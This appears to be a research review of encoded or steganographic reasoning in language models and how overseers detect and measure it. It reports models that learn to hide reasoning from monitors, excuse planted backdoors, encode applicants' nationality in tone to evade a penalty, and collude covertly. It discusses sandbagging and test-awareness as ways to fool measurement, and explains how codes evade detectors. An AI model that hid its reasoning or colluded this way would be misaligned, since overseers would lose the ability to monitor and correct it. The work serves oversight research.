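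These results are weaker evidence about other models and larger training runs. Anthropic used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a commercial training run does, and says its results are not an argument for training against reasoning overseers. The overseers were also looking for a known problem, backdoors. Oversight would be harder for a developer who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Anthropic also can't be sure that persuasion was all that happened in the second version, because there is no good way to establish how a given stretch of reasoning affects the answer.

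### Codes that models failed to find

Anthropic suspected that its model had run into the problem of partial codes, in which half-disguised reasoning may work less well and still get caught just as often. To test this, the company gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, an easier task. The model had to solve maths problems and earned extra reward if its reasoning did not look like ordinary maths or English to another model. The reasoning did not have to look innocent, and the extra reward rose gradually as it became less legible, so that small steps would be rewarded.

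The model never learned to encode its reasoning. Against a simple judge, it learned to write a block of gibberish and then reason normally underneath, which earned the extra reward without any encoding. Against a stricter judge, it did not learn illegible reasoning even with ten times as much training as it had needed to learn the gibberish trick. The longest runs covered about four million attempts, but even the longest runs with illegible reasoning scored far below very short runs with legible reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weaker evidence than the main experiment because the model was so small and this experiment lacked proper baselines.

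Skaf and colleagues' model was only twice that size, yet in one training run it learned a code. It had to replace only two words and could leave the rest in plain English, whereas the judge in Anthropic's experiment penalised the whole text. The two results are compatible if small models can learn to swap a few words but cannot invent a new written form for their reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion parameters learned to fool an overseer almost completely when training rewarded it for doing so. In another condition, the model took much longer to learn this but still fooled the overseer in 90% of cases by the end. Extreme encoded reasoning appeared in one run, but the paper describes such strategies as "neither reliable nor consistent".

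The overseer rejected the encoded text very often in that run, so the code was conspicuous. But the run also scored by far the highest on another part of the reward, a bonus for reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. The paper suggests having a different model judge whether the reasoning helps, since a code that the other model can't read would then get no bonus.

The same kind of bonus may also help to repair damaged reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) list optimisation against an overseer as one cause of less informative reasoning. They trained models to make their reasoning more predictive of their output. In three test models with degraded reasoning, this recovered most or all of what had been lost. In models without such damage, it made overseers better at predicting unsafe behaviour. A private code is very unlikely to have produced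 that improvement, because the overseers could not have read it.

### Reasoning inside an innocent answer

Schulz and colleagues separated the skills that hidden reasoning requires and trained the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on each. They switched off its chain of thought and had it write in its ordinary answer, because models have limited control over their chains of thought, so a failure there would have been hard to interpret. The model had to follow a quantity with two possible values through five changes, like the coin in the earlier experiment. The prompt described a code for the values. When the model was trained to write hidden text, it earned reward for each value that a program could decode, but the reward was lower the more suspicious the answer looked to an overseer, GPT-5-mini.

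| What the model had to do | Accuracy of the encoded values |
|---|---|
| Work out the values in a code that anyone could see was odd | Near-perfect almost at once |
| Hide given values in the answer to a maths question | Near-perfect after about 100 training steps |
| Work out the values and hide them in such an answer | 69% after 760 steps, against 50% by chance |

The overseer's penalty can't explain the last result, because the model learned to hide values it was given despite facing the same penalty. As in the prompt-based tests, it got the first value right but was close to chance from the third onwards. Letting it design its own code did not help.

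Under supervised fine-tuning, some models did learn to reason this way. Schulz and colleagues tried eleven combinations of two hidden tasks and six models. In six of them, the model learned, but needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as it took to learn to hide given values. In the other five, it did not learn within the training budget, which in two cases was only about twice the budget for messages. One model was still at 52% after 21,000 steps.

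The one clear exception was when the visible task was to try out different ways of packing a set of items. The same Qwen model went from chance to perfect accuracy over nine hidden steps in about 20 training steps, and its answers looked less suspicious as it improved. The choice of which packings to try is supposed to be arbitrary, so the model could use the hidden values to choose them without making its answer worse. Schulz and colleagues think this meant the model didn't have to do two jobs at once. GPT-5.5 managed the same task over 24 hidden steps from examples in the prompt alone. It reached 92% accuracy on the hidden question, against 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. The eight other models in that test failed.

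These runs rewarded or demonstrated each hidden step, which ordinary training would not do. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the packing experiment and rewarded only the final hidden answer. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 100% accuracy by training step 30, and it began to record every intermediate value in its packings although nothing rewarded it for that. The prompt still gave the model the code, so this doesn't show that it would have invented one. But in each of their settings only the more capable model learned, and the researchers could not afford larger reinforcement-learning runs on frontier models. They also warn that software agents make many similarly arbitrary choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program.

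## How can hidden capacity be estimated once the detector has been a training target?

After training a model against a detector, a developer can easily measure the share of texts that the detector flags. This flag rate is a *leakage proxy*, a measured stand-in for covert capacity, but training has lowered it whether or not the model still hides anything. Even with a detector that no model has trained against, a low flag rate does not set an upper limit on how much hidden information a text can carry.

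### Undetectable text can still carry bits

If a steganographic scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, a detector that flags 2% of innocent texts also flags 2% of the texts that carry messages, whether each text hides one bit or hundreds.

Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that the number of hidden bits per unit of text shrank towards zero in earlier perfectly secure schemes, and proves that it need not. The proof covers sources that draw each symbol independently, which no human language does. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to any source whose probabilities the sender and receiver know, including the output of a language model.

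A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. Suppose it would write "can" 75% of the time and "is able to" 25% of the time. The sender first scrambles its message with the shared key, so that the bits look like coin flips, and then uses those bits in place of the random choice. Two scrambled bits have four equally likely values. If three of them lead to "can" and the fourth leads to "is able to", both phrases appear exactly as often as before.

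A receiver who reads "is able to" learns both bits. Reading "can" rules out only one of the four possible values, which gives the receiver log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and later words narrow down the rest. The average is 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits, which is the full entropy (unpredictability, in bits) of the choice of phrase.

Mathematicians call such a matching of two distributions, which leaves each unchanged, a *coupling*. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and that it carries the most information when the coupling's entropy is as low as possible. They then hid 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured difference between outputs with and without messages was no larger than the computer's rounding error. For three earlier methods without a guarantee of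 perfect security, the difference was many orders of magnitude larger. The most thorough version of the new method also carried more bits relative to the available entropy than the earlier methods did. Both results held for text, speech and images.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticises the method for occasional decoding errors and for the amount of computation it needs with a full vocabulary, but neither drawback helps a detector. A more important limitation is that sender and receiver must share a key and know the exact distribution of innocent text, and the text must reach the receiver unaltered. Skaf and colleagues' models learned nothing like this, and there is no reason to think that ordinary training would produce it. Still, the result shows that a good detector's failure to find anything in a text does not prove that the text hides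 little.

### Bits sent and bits decoded

To measure capacity, one has to look at what the receiver gets. Roger and Greenblatt define it as the mutual information between the message *M* that the sender hides and the message *M̂* that the receiver decodes:

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the message before decoding, which is *n* bits if all 2ⁿ messages are equally likely. H(M | M̂) is the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The capacity is the difference between the two, so in this case it is *n* bits if the receiver always decodes correctly and zero if the receiver can only guess.

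Estimating the second term directly would take a huge number of trials, because a 30-bit message has about a billion possible values. Roger and Greenblatt instead count how often the whole message arrives without an error, a frequency they call *f*, and assume that every failure scrambles the message completely. The decoded message is then right with probability *f*, and each of the 2ⁿ − 1 other messages is the true one with probability (1 − f)/(2ⁿ − 1). Subtracting the entropy of that distribution from *n* gives their estimator:

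C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

If an 8-bit message arrives intact half the time, the second term is 0.5 and the third is 0.5 × log₂ 510, or about 4.5, so C is about 8 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 3 bits. This is one bit less than half of 8 because the receiver is uncertain whether a particular message arrived intact. That uncertainty never reduces C by more than one bit, so for long messages C is close to *f* × *n*.

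A sender can reliably achieve a capacity of 3 bits per text only by spreading its message over many texts and adding redundancy to correct errors, so any single text may not deliver three bits correctly. Two agents that exchange hundreds of messages can do this, but a model that needs each hidden step to work out the next mostly can't, so the same capacity is less useful to it.

The assumption about failures can make the estimate far too low, because it counts a near miss as a total loss. Consider two invented channels for 8-bit messages. In the first, half the messages arrive intact and the rest arrive scrambled. In the second, every message arrives with exactly one wrong bit, at a random position. The receiver on the second channel has only eight candidates to consider, so the true capacity is 8 − log₂ 8 = 5 bits, although no message ever arrives intact. Roger and Greenblatt also tried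 two other estimators, one that treats each bit as a channel of its own and one that counts how many bits are wrong in each message. With unlimited data, the three would give these results:

| Method | Half the messages intact | Always one wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| True capacity | 3.0 bits | 5.0 bits |
| Counting perfect messages | 3.0 bits | 0.0 bits |
| Treating each bit separately | 1.5 bits | 3.7 bits |
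| Counting wrong bits per message | 3.0 bits | 5.0 bits |

The last method looks best here, but with limited data it finds patterns in noise. On 256 random 30-bit messages, which had no pattern to find, it gave an estimate of 0.1 bits. Roger and Greenblatt kept the first method because it was simple and needed little computation, and say the choice did not affect their results much.

Small samples limit the first method too. If a decoder fails on all 256 attempts at a 30-bit message, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, or roughly a quarter of a bit per text. The failures therefore support an upper bound of about that size for this decoder, but don't establish that it recovers nothing.

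### A floor and a ceiling

Any decoder that works gives a lower bound on capacity. Decoding can lose information but can't create it, so if one decoder recovers 3 bits about the message, the text held at least 3 bits. If a decoder recovers nothing, the text may still hold information that a different decoder could recover.

A text's entropy sets an upper bound on its hidden capacity, because the text can't carry more information than it takes to specify which of all the possible texts the sender wrote. Roger and Greenblatt added up the uncertainty at each token for answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The average was 783 bits for an answer of about 1,270 characters on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, and 521 bits on a set of maths questions, where the model has less freedom. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems (2008)* shows that, for a class of simple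 random sources, a perfectly secure scheme can get arbitrarily close to the source's entropy if the blocks of text are long enough.

The ceiling also helps check large claims. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes. They give the speech model's entropy as 0.35 bits per token and the sound as 24,000 samples a second. If each sample is one token, 30 seconds contain about 252,000 bits of entropy, or some 32 kilobytes, so they probably meant 225 kilobits.

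The ceiling on hidden capacity has to reflect how unpredictable the text is to someone who doesn't know the secret. If a developer computes it from the sender's own probabilities while the secret is in the sender's prompt, the result leaves out the variation that the secret causes. A sender that always writes the same text for the same secret would then appear to have no entropy, even though it could be sending a lot of hidden information. It is safer to have another model predict the texts without access to the secret. On average, that model needs at least as many bits to encode the texts as their true entropy, so the bound holds even if the model predicts badly, though it will then be loose.

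Some of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes hid several bits per answer, about a hundredth of the entropy, without a noticeable loss of quality. The true capacity of such answers may lie anywhere between those two figures. Roger and Greenblatt try to find a tighter upper bound than the entropy. They wrote their encoders and decoders as programs that can call language models any number of times, and they argue that, assuming these programs do at least as well as anything a model could do by itself, the number of bits they transmit is also an upper limit for the model.

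That assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. A program can run many steps in sequence, use hash functions and rely on a scheme that both ends agreed in advance, and its author can spend hundreds of hours on it. A model writing ordinary text has none of these advantages, so the estimate may be too high. It may be too low because, as Roger and Greenblatt accept, a long reinforcement-learning run might find regularities in language that no human engineer would think of. Their figures are a solid lower bound on what text can carry, but they are an upper bound on what a model can hide only as long as engineers are better than models at hiding information.

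### Counting what the message is good for

Even a tight estimate in bits would not show how much the hidden information affects decisions, which an overseer also cares about. A thousand hidden bits about the weather may affect decisions less than one bit that tells a trading agent whether to buy. The steganographic gap measures this effect.

Anwar and colleagues start from *usable information*, which is how much a text raises the best score a reader can achieve on a task. The task has a correct answer, such as whether a loan application will succeed, and the score could be accuracy. Unlike information in the ordinary mathematical sense, usable information depends on the reader. A French text has none for a reader who knows only English, and an encrypted text has none for a reader without the key. Translating or decrypting a text makes the information in it more usable without adding any.

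They then compare the receiver with the sentinel, which does not know the encoding:

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

normalised gap = gap / usable information for the receiver

Suppose a receiver answers 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly on its own and 90% after reading another model's notes, while the same notes take the sentinel from 50% to 60%. The notes raise the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three quarters of the benefit the receiver gets from the notes isn't available to the sentinel.

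The normalised gap does not measure the size of the effect. If the receiver had gone from 50% to 54% and the sentinel from 50% to 51%, the normalised gap would again be 0.75, but the actual gap would be three points, which could easily be noise, so both numbers are needed. Neither measures the number of hidden bits, since a text could contain hundreds of them and still not produce a gap of more than 50 points on a yes-or-no question.

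The gap can expose even a perfectly secure message, because a message that helps the receiver make better decisions will change the receiver's answers. Anwar and colleagues also show how their measure relates to the classical one. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a hidden message, half of the texts do, and the receiver always knows which. The receiver's accuracy then rises from 50% to 100%. If the best possible detector has an advantage of *a* (its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate), the sentinel's accuracy can reach at most (1 + *a*)/2, and the normalised gap is 1 − *a*. The gap is 1 when the scheme is perfectly secure, 0.95 for the first section's warden with an advantage of 0.05, and 0 when the detector never makes a mistake.

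### How the gap behaved in tests

Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly had to simulate the hiding. In the simplest test, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, exam questions and coin-flip puzzles. The same model then acted as the receiver and got this reasoning unchanged, while the sentinel got a copy in which each word had some chance of appearing in a simple letter cipher. When the sentinel was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher.

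This is a good test of the measuring instrument but no evidence about models, because the researchers did the hiding. They came closer to the real case when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted backdoors in programs. The task was to work out from the reasoning which input would trigger the backdoor, and the gap grew as the model received more training in the cipher. The gap also appeared between small models that had learned different sets of code words.

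The first test gave negative gaps when the sentinel had only three billion parameters and few words were in cipher. The small model was much worse at the questions on its own, so it gained more from reading the reasoning than the large one. A weak sentinel can therefore cause the test to miss a real message. If a receiver improves from 80% to 95% and a weak sentinel from 40% to 65%, the gap is 15 − 25 = −10 points, even if the receiver's whole improvement comes from hidden content.

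A weak sentinel can also produce a gap when there is no hidden content. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement from which a competent reader gets 69% of answers right, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer gets 50%, a gap of 19 points. They recommend using several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with the most capable sentinels is better evidence of an encoding than one that appears only with the weakest.

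A sentinel's general capability isn't always enough. GPT-5 sentinels showed larger gaps on the cipher than GPT-4.1 sentinels did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's own family may share some of its habits, or that the newer model's stricter safeguards interfered. In another test, where a model had learned to write a code word for each side of the coin, the gap narrowed as the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the code words more often. A sentinel that has to answer at once will tend to overstate how steganographic a text is.

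An unfamiliar style can have the same effect. Anwar and colleagues taught a model six ways of encoding an applicant's nationality in a loan summary. As the receiver, the model did 27 to 52 points better than a sentinel that had learned from ordinary summaries, so the gap revealed all six encodings. But one of the largest gaps arose partly because the encoded summaries were long and full of hedging, while the sentinel had learned from short lists. When the sentinel first rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and about a third of the gap disappeared.

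### The choice of task

The same text can have a large gap on one task and none on another. The letter cipher changes words but not digits. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to mathematical reasoning without first spelling out the numbers, the normalised gap for finding the answer never rose above about 0.15, even with every word in cipher, presumably because the sentinel could read the answer off the equations. They then inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts and asked both models whether a text contained one. On this task, the gap rose steeply with the amount of cipher.

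A gap of zero means that the text gives the receiver no special advantage on the task in question, but the text may still contain hidden content. A watermark that a company might embed to mark text as its own is a harmless example. It carries bits that a detector might find, but they don't help anyone answer a question about the text.

A model can break the developer's rule even when the gap is zero. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning applicants' nationality, although the loan decisions in its training data depended on it. The model wrote about one nationality in a more negative tone than the other, then predicted the decision from its own summary with about 90% accuracy. An untrained copy of the model could read the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap and, by this measure, the encoding was public rather than steganographic. A developer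 who wanted nationality to play no part would still have a problem, which a filter for names of nationalities would miss. In an earlier version of the experiment by other researchers, the model started with a similar public code and, after much more training, moved to a private one that produced a gap.

Anwar and colleagues prove two general limits. The first is that for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks can reduce the number of messages that escape but never increase it. The second is that a test can miss a message whose use depends on context the test leaves out. For example, a hidden message might mean "do the opposite of what the morning's signal suggests". Even a receiver that decodes this message perfectly can't use it without the signal, so a test that omits the signal finds a gap of zero, although the receiver has both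 in deployment. A model's belief about whether it is being tested could play the same role as the signal.

### Three requirements

The method works only if the overseer can intercept the text and replay it separately to the receiver and the sentinel, which excludes unknown outside receivers. If an assistant publishes a blog post and another company's model picks up a message in it, the overseer has the text but no receiver to test. Decoders can still give a lower bound on hidden capacity, and entropy an upper bound, but the overseer cannot measure the gap between the receiver and the sentinel.

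Researchers must also be able to observe the receiver's response without causing real-world harm. They can test written answers and most tool calls in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment. An irreversible payment or an instruction to a factory machine needs a convincing simulation, and the method does not apply without one.

The third requirement is that the message takes effect during the test. A receiver might instead act on an instruction a month later, or after a particular event. Anwar and colleagues regard this as the main security weakness of their approach. They consider all three requirements met for its main use, checking the reasoning a single model writes for itself within one response.

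The receiver might also underperform deliberately (*sandbagging*), which would hide its advantage and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues reply that this is harder than it sounds. Ignoring the text altogether would be conspicuous, so the receiver would have to roughly match the sentinel's performance, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. This argument is reasonable for a receiver that doesn't know much about its overseers, but weaker if the receiver can guess which sentinel a developer would be likely to choose.

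### A measuring procedure

These methods complement each other, and a developer can combine them after freezing the model's weights. Roger and Greenblatt have the defender act after the model is trained because a developer would do the same in practice, and a frozen model can't adapt to the defence. The detector used in training should then serve only as a record of what the model learned to avoid.

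The estimator for *n*-bit messages needs the true message to compare with the decoded one, but nobody knows what a trained model's hidden message is, or whether there is one. The developer can instead give the sender a secret at random, for example "buy" in half the prompts and "sell" in the other half, and keep everything else the same. Any connection between the secret and the text must then have come from the sender.

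Researchers can now train new detectors and decoders from scratch on some of these texts and test them on the rest. The detectors try to tell whether a text's sender had a secret, and the decoders try to recover it. It is best to use several designs and to test them on other subjects too, since Barrett and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind often rely on accidental features of one sample. If the best decoder identifies the secret correctly 80% of the time, the estimator with *n* = 1 and *f* = 0.8 gives about 0.28 bits per text, though the old detector might have flagged almost none of the same texts.

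A decoder may find information that the receiver never uses. For example, the sender might write a little more gloomily about shares it has been told to sell, and the receiver might ignore the difference. To test whether the receiver uses the information, the developer can give it a text written for the opposite secret and see whether its decision changes. For a model that reasons for its own use, the developer can run the same test by forcing a symbol into the reasoning, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin. The developer can then measure the gap on a list of worrying tasks, with more than one sentinel, to see how much of the effect depends on a private code.

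The result should be a range. For the invented trading assistant, the lower bound might be 0.28 bits per message about whether to buy or sell, and the upper bound about 700 bits per message in total. The report might also give a gap of 30 points on trading decisions with the strongest sentinel and state that nobody tested receivers outside the company. Better decoders may raise the lower bound, and a better model of the text may reduce the upper bound.

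The range applies only to the model that the developer froze. If the developer retrains the model to lower the figures, the new detectors and decoders become training targets too, and the next measurement needs a fresh set.

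## Does an encoding that evades one overseer evade others?

A developer may have several overseers that were not used in a model's training. Whether they catch what the training overseer now misses depends on how they work. A more capable reader, such as a larger model or a patient human, tries to understand the text. Another existing detector looks for statistical traces of encodings that its makers had examples of. A newly trained detector learns from the model's latest output.

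A small invented code shows how one overseer can miss an encoding that another catches. Suppose innocent writers choose between "can" and "is able to" with equal probability each time. A sender makes every choice twice in a row so that the receiver can spot slips. A detector that counts words raises no alarm, because the split between the two phrases is still even. A careful reader finds nothing odd either, because the phrases mean the same thing. But a detector that compares neighbouring choices finds that the pairs always match, and ten pairs would all match in only about one in 1,024 innocent texts. Penalising the sender whenever the word counter raised an alarm would not have removed this pattern, because the pattern never triggered one.

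### What a general reader finds in the loan summaries

The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues compared a penalty with a general reader. A seven-billion-parameter model read a loan application, wrote a summary and then predicted the decision from the summary alone. In the training data, the answer was "reject" for every English applicant and "accept" for every Welsh one. A legitimate rule of accepting people whose income exceeded their expenses matched those answers only 70% of the time. The trained model got about 90% right by describing English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone.

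The overseer in training was a language model twice the size of the one it supervised, rather than a list of banned words. It penalised even indirect allusions to nationality, but it did not detect the encoding in tone.

Anwar and colleagues then removed the nationality from the application, so that any clue had to come from the summary. They gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and asked both models two questions.

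| Question about the applicant | Trained model's accuracy | Untrained copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the nationality? | 44% | 46% |
| What is the loan decision? | 88% | 88% |

Neither model could identify the nationality better than chance, but both could predict the decision. This makes sense if the summaries encode nationality through tone. Any model trained on a lot of text can predict a rejection from a gloomy summary, but nothing in the summary connects gloom with England. An overseer can therefore predict the decision from the summary but will find nothing in it that reveals the applicant's nationality. To link nationality to the decision, a developer would have to change only the nationality on an application and check whether the summary's tone changes.

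On the loan decision, the normalised gap (the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel can't get) was −1. The trained model, as receiver, gained 11 percentage points from the summary, so the untrained copy, as sentinel, gained about 22. Both ended at 88%, so the trained model gained less only because it had started from a higher score.

The experiment is good evidence about who can read a tone code, but it doesn't show that a penalty leads models to develop one. In an earlier stage of training, Anwar and colleagues directly rewarded the model for writing about the two groups in different tones, so it did not discover the code by itself.

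The original version of the experiment had no such stage. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which found the tone through the reward for correct decisions. They also gave its summaries to a frozen, untrained copy. The copy earned slightly less reward than the trained model early in training and around 50% less by the end.

A rough calculation suggests that a reader earning 50% of the model's average reward could be getting no use out of the code. Each decision earned +1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't, so a model that is right 90% of the time earns 0.8 on average. A reader that earned half of that, 0.4, would be right 70% of the time, which is the accuracy possible from the applicants' finances alone.

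Farquhar and colleagues interpret the change as a move from a tone that anyone could follow to a code that the trained model read better and the outside reader read less well. The 50% figure alone would not establish that, because they found about the same difference for a model trained with their own method, which keeps the reward for the decision from influencing the summary. That model wrote neutral summaries and only learned to make the decisions the data rewarded, so a trained receiver can outperform an untrained reader through practice, without any private code. Two other findings support their interpretation, namely that the difference started small and grew, and that the tone depended on nationality. If they are right, a general reader who understands a model's code today may not understand it after more training.

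### Readers who know part of a code

Anwar and colleagues also tested how much a reader gains from knowing some of a code. They trained three versions of a small model on the coin puzzle, in which the model tracks a coin through a series of flips. One version reasoned in plain words, another used one code word for each side of the coin, and the third used two for each side. The prompt supplied the code words, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can invent a code.

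The four-word model was always the receiver, and each of the three versions was the sentinel in turn. Gains are increases in accuracy, so a gain of 0.52 is 52 percentage points.

| How much of the code the sentinel knew | Receiver's gain from the text | Sentinel's gain from the text | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two of the four words | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
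| All of it | 0.52 | about 0.52 | about 0 |

For the sentinel that had two of the four words, the gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15. As a share of the receiver's gain, that is 0.15/0.52 ≈ 0.29, so the sentinel missed 29% of the benefit although it lacked half the words. If it had decoded only the texts that ended in one of its two words and guessed at the rest, it would have missed about half the benefit, assuming the model used all four words equally often. It probably used the surrounding steps to infer what the other two words meant in some of the texts.

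The gap was 0.70 when the receiver used the two-word code and the sentinel knew neither word. The sentinel also lacked two words here, but it missed far more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the number of code words a sentinel knows is a poor guide to what it gets from a text, so that has to be measured.

These sentinels had to answer immediately. Giving sentinels more time to reason narrowed the gap on the two-word code at both 3 and 14 billion parameters (see the previous section). They were told not to solve the puzzle from scratch, so the improvement should come from reading the text.

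An ordinary overseer may not do as well, for two reasons. The sentinels had instructions to decode any code words, which an overseer doing a routine check would not have. They could also test their guesses, because the puzzle's question states which side the coin started on and when it changed. A guessed meaning that fits every step is probably right. If a colluding agent sends private information that the overseer has never seen, the overseer has nothing to check its guesses against, and more time to reason may help much less.

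More capable overseers did not always recover more of the hidden information. On the cipher that Anwar and colleagues taught GPT-4.1, GPT-5 recovered nothing as the sentinel, giving a normalised gap of 1.00 with the most heavily trained receiver. With the same receiver, the gap was 0.20 for GPT-4.1, 0.30 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.35 for GPT-5-mini.

But GPT-5 often returned an empty reply to the cipher, even when the prompt presented the task as decoding. The blank replies reveal little about whether GPT-5 could have read the text, so the comparison is weak evidence that models of one family understand each other's codes. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini performed about equally well in the last version, although GPT-5-mini had done clearly worse in the earlier versions. For a developer, an overseer that gives no answer has failed whatever the reason, and the failure is easy to overlook if the software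 counts a blank reply as "nothing found".

### Other detectors and other kinds of text

Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, have long known that detectors can fail on unfamiliar material. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained two language models as detectors on one encoding or one kind of text and tested them on others. These detectors transferred better than earlier ones, but differences between collections of text remained "a significant challenge". The detectors relied partly on how fluent and sensible the writing seemed, and a passage that looks suspicious among film reviews may be ordinary among tweets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) cites methods built to adapt a detector to a new kind of text.

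For this reason, Dimgba and Williams want every detection result to state which models, encodings and kinds of text it covers. The problem is acute for chains of thought, which differ from the reviews, news and tweets that researchers usually train such detectors on. This difference also makes evasion easy to overestimate. Suppose that, before anyone has trained a model to avoid detection, a detector catches 80% of hidden messages in news articles but only 50% in mathematical reasoning. If it then catches 45% in the mathematical reasoning of a model trained against a different detector, 30 points of the 35-point shortfall are due to the change in the kind of text, and only 5 could be due to evasion.

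Developers would most like to know whether a code produced by training against one detector also evades others, but no published study appears to have measured this for codes that models develop under a penalty. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) came close in *TI-StegoAlign*, where they trained a system for hiding messages partly on the score of one fixed detector and tested it against several. They report a relative improvement of 6.3% over the strongest earlier methods, with benefits that varied between detectors and kinds of text. But the researchers designed the code themselves, and an improvement over other methods doesn't show how much of the evasion learned against one detector carried over to the rest.

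A similar question arises for detectors that judge only whether a person or a program wrote a text. *StealthRL* (2026) trained a rewriting model against some of these detectors and tested it on two others that were not used in training. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in which contestants don't see the detectors used for judging. The team trained against a stand-in detector and found that its model avoided detection mainly by simplifying its language, not by writing more like a person.

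The contest's format would suit hidden messages well, because contestants can't tailor a code to a detector they have never seen. But its results don't carry over to hidden messages. As Dimgba and Williams point out, a detector of hidden messages may have to distinguish between two texts by the same model, only one of which contains a message, and being good at recognising machine writing doesn't guarantee that it can.

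The best evidence of this kind from language-model training concerns persuasion rather than encoding. Anthropic's model learned to make excuses for its backdoors, which worked on the overseer that read its reasoning. A second overseer read only the program, so it never saw the excuses. Two detectors that look for similar statistical traces in the same text would be much less independent than these two overseers.

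Some detectors read a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tested two types, and at least one of them caught every model with a planted code. The researchers had not yet trained any model to evade the detectors.

### A detector trained on the new code

Earlier results with small networks suggest that a new opponent often recovers information that the opponent used in training missed. Anwar and colleagues' six planted codes for nationality, which the last section used to test the gap, let us compare those results with language models. The receiver, which learned from encoded summaries, predicted every loan decision correctly. The sentinel, which learned from ordinary summaries, scored 68% on ordinary summaries and between 66% and 74% on four of the six codes, so it got little or nothing from those codes. It scored below 66% on the other two.

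One of the four resembled the tone in the main loan experiment, describing the same education and job favourably for one group and unfavourably for the other. The sentinel scored 72% on it, whereas the untrained copy in the main experiment had followed the tone easily. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but training on ordinary summaries may have made the sentinel rely on the figures and disregard the tone. If so, training a detector only on innocent text can make it worse at detecting some codes.

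The receiver's perfect score suggests that a new detector could learn these codes too, if it had encoded examples with the right labels. Developers can produce such labels by giving the sender a random secret, as described in the last section. But each of these codes followed one fixed rule, and no training had pushed them to avoid detection. A new detector might need many more examples to learn a code that combined several features or changed with the subject.

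Some codes will defeat every new detector as well. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, derives a limit from standard results in statistics:

catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε (epsilon) is the relative entropy between innocent and encoded text, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. It is zero for a perfectly secure code. If ε is 0.005, then √(0.005/2) = 0.05, so a detector that flags 1% of innocent texts can catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of encoded texts, however capable it is and whatever it has learned from. The limit applies to any method that judges the text alone, but not to one that compares the receiver with a sentinel.

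An overseer can improve its chances by judging many messages together. If the messages are independent, their ε values add up, so a hundred messages with an ε of 0.005 each total 0.5, and the limit rises from 6% to 51%. For an overseer that sees only a quarter of those messages, the limit is 26%. These are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse.

The formula also shows why evading one detector is such weak evidence of evading another. Penalising a detector's flags reduces that detector's catch rate but does not necessarily reduce ε. The invented code with the doubled phrases evaded the word counter completely, even though its ε was large. All detectors are guaranteed to fail only if training makes the encoded text close to innocent text in every respect.

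### Agents that keep adapting

In the cases so far, the code stayed the same while the overseer changed. Ghanem considers agents from different companies that interact and keep rewriting their code to avoid a detector. Suppliers' agents might secretly agree on who wins each round of an auction, or reviewers' agents might inflate one another's scores. The overseer can't look inside the other companies' models and may see only some of the messages.

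Ghanem's proposed detector combines five signals:

- whether an agent's output predicts the outcome across repeated runs, for example which supplier wins
- whether the results would look the same if the agents' identities were shuffled
- how the wording differs from that of innocent text in the same setting
- the timing of messages
- the order and content of calls to software tools

A code that avoids unusual wording may still be detectable from the timing or from its effect on outcomes, so the agents have to suppress all five signals at once. They know how the detector works, but not which runs without collusion were used to set its threshold. They adapt through their prompts, without changes to their weights.

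The detector's performance is unknown because Ghanem labels every number in the results tables an illustrative placeholder, to be replaced by measurements later. The placeholders show near-perfect detection of a fixed code and a steady decline as the agents adapt, which is what Ghanem expects to find.

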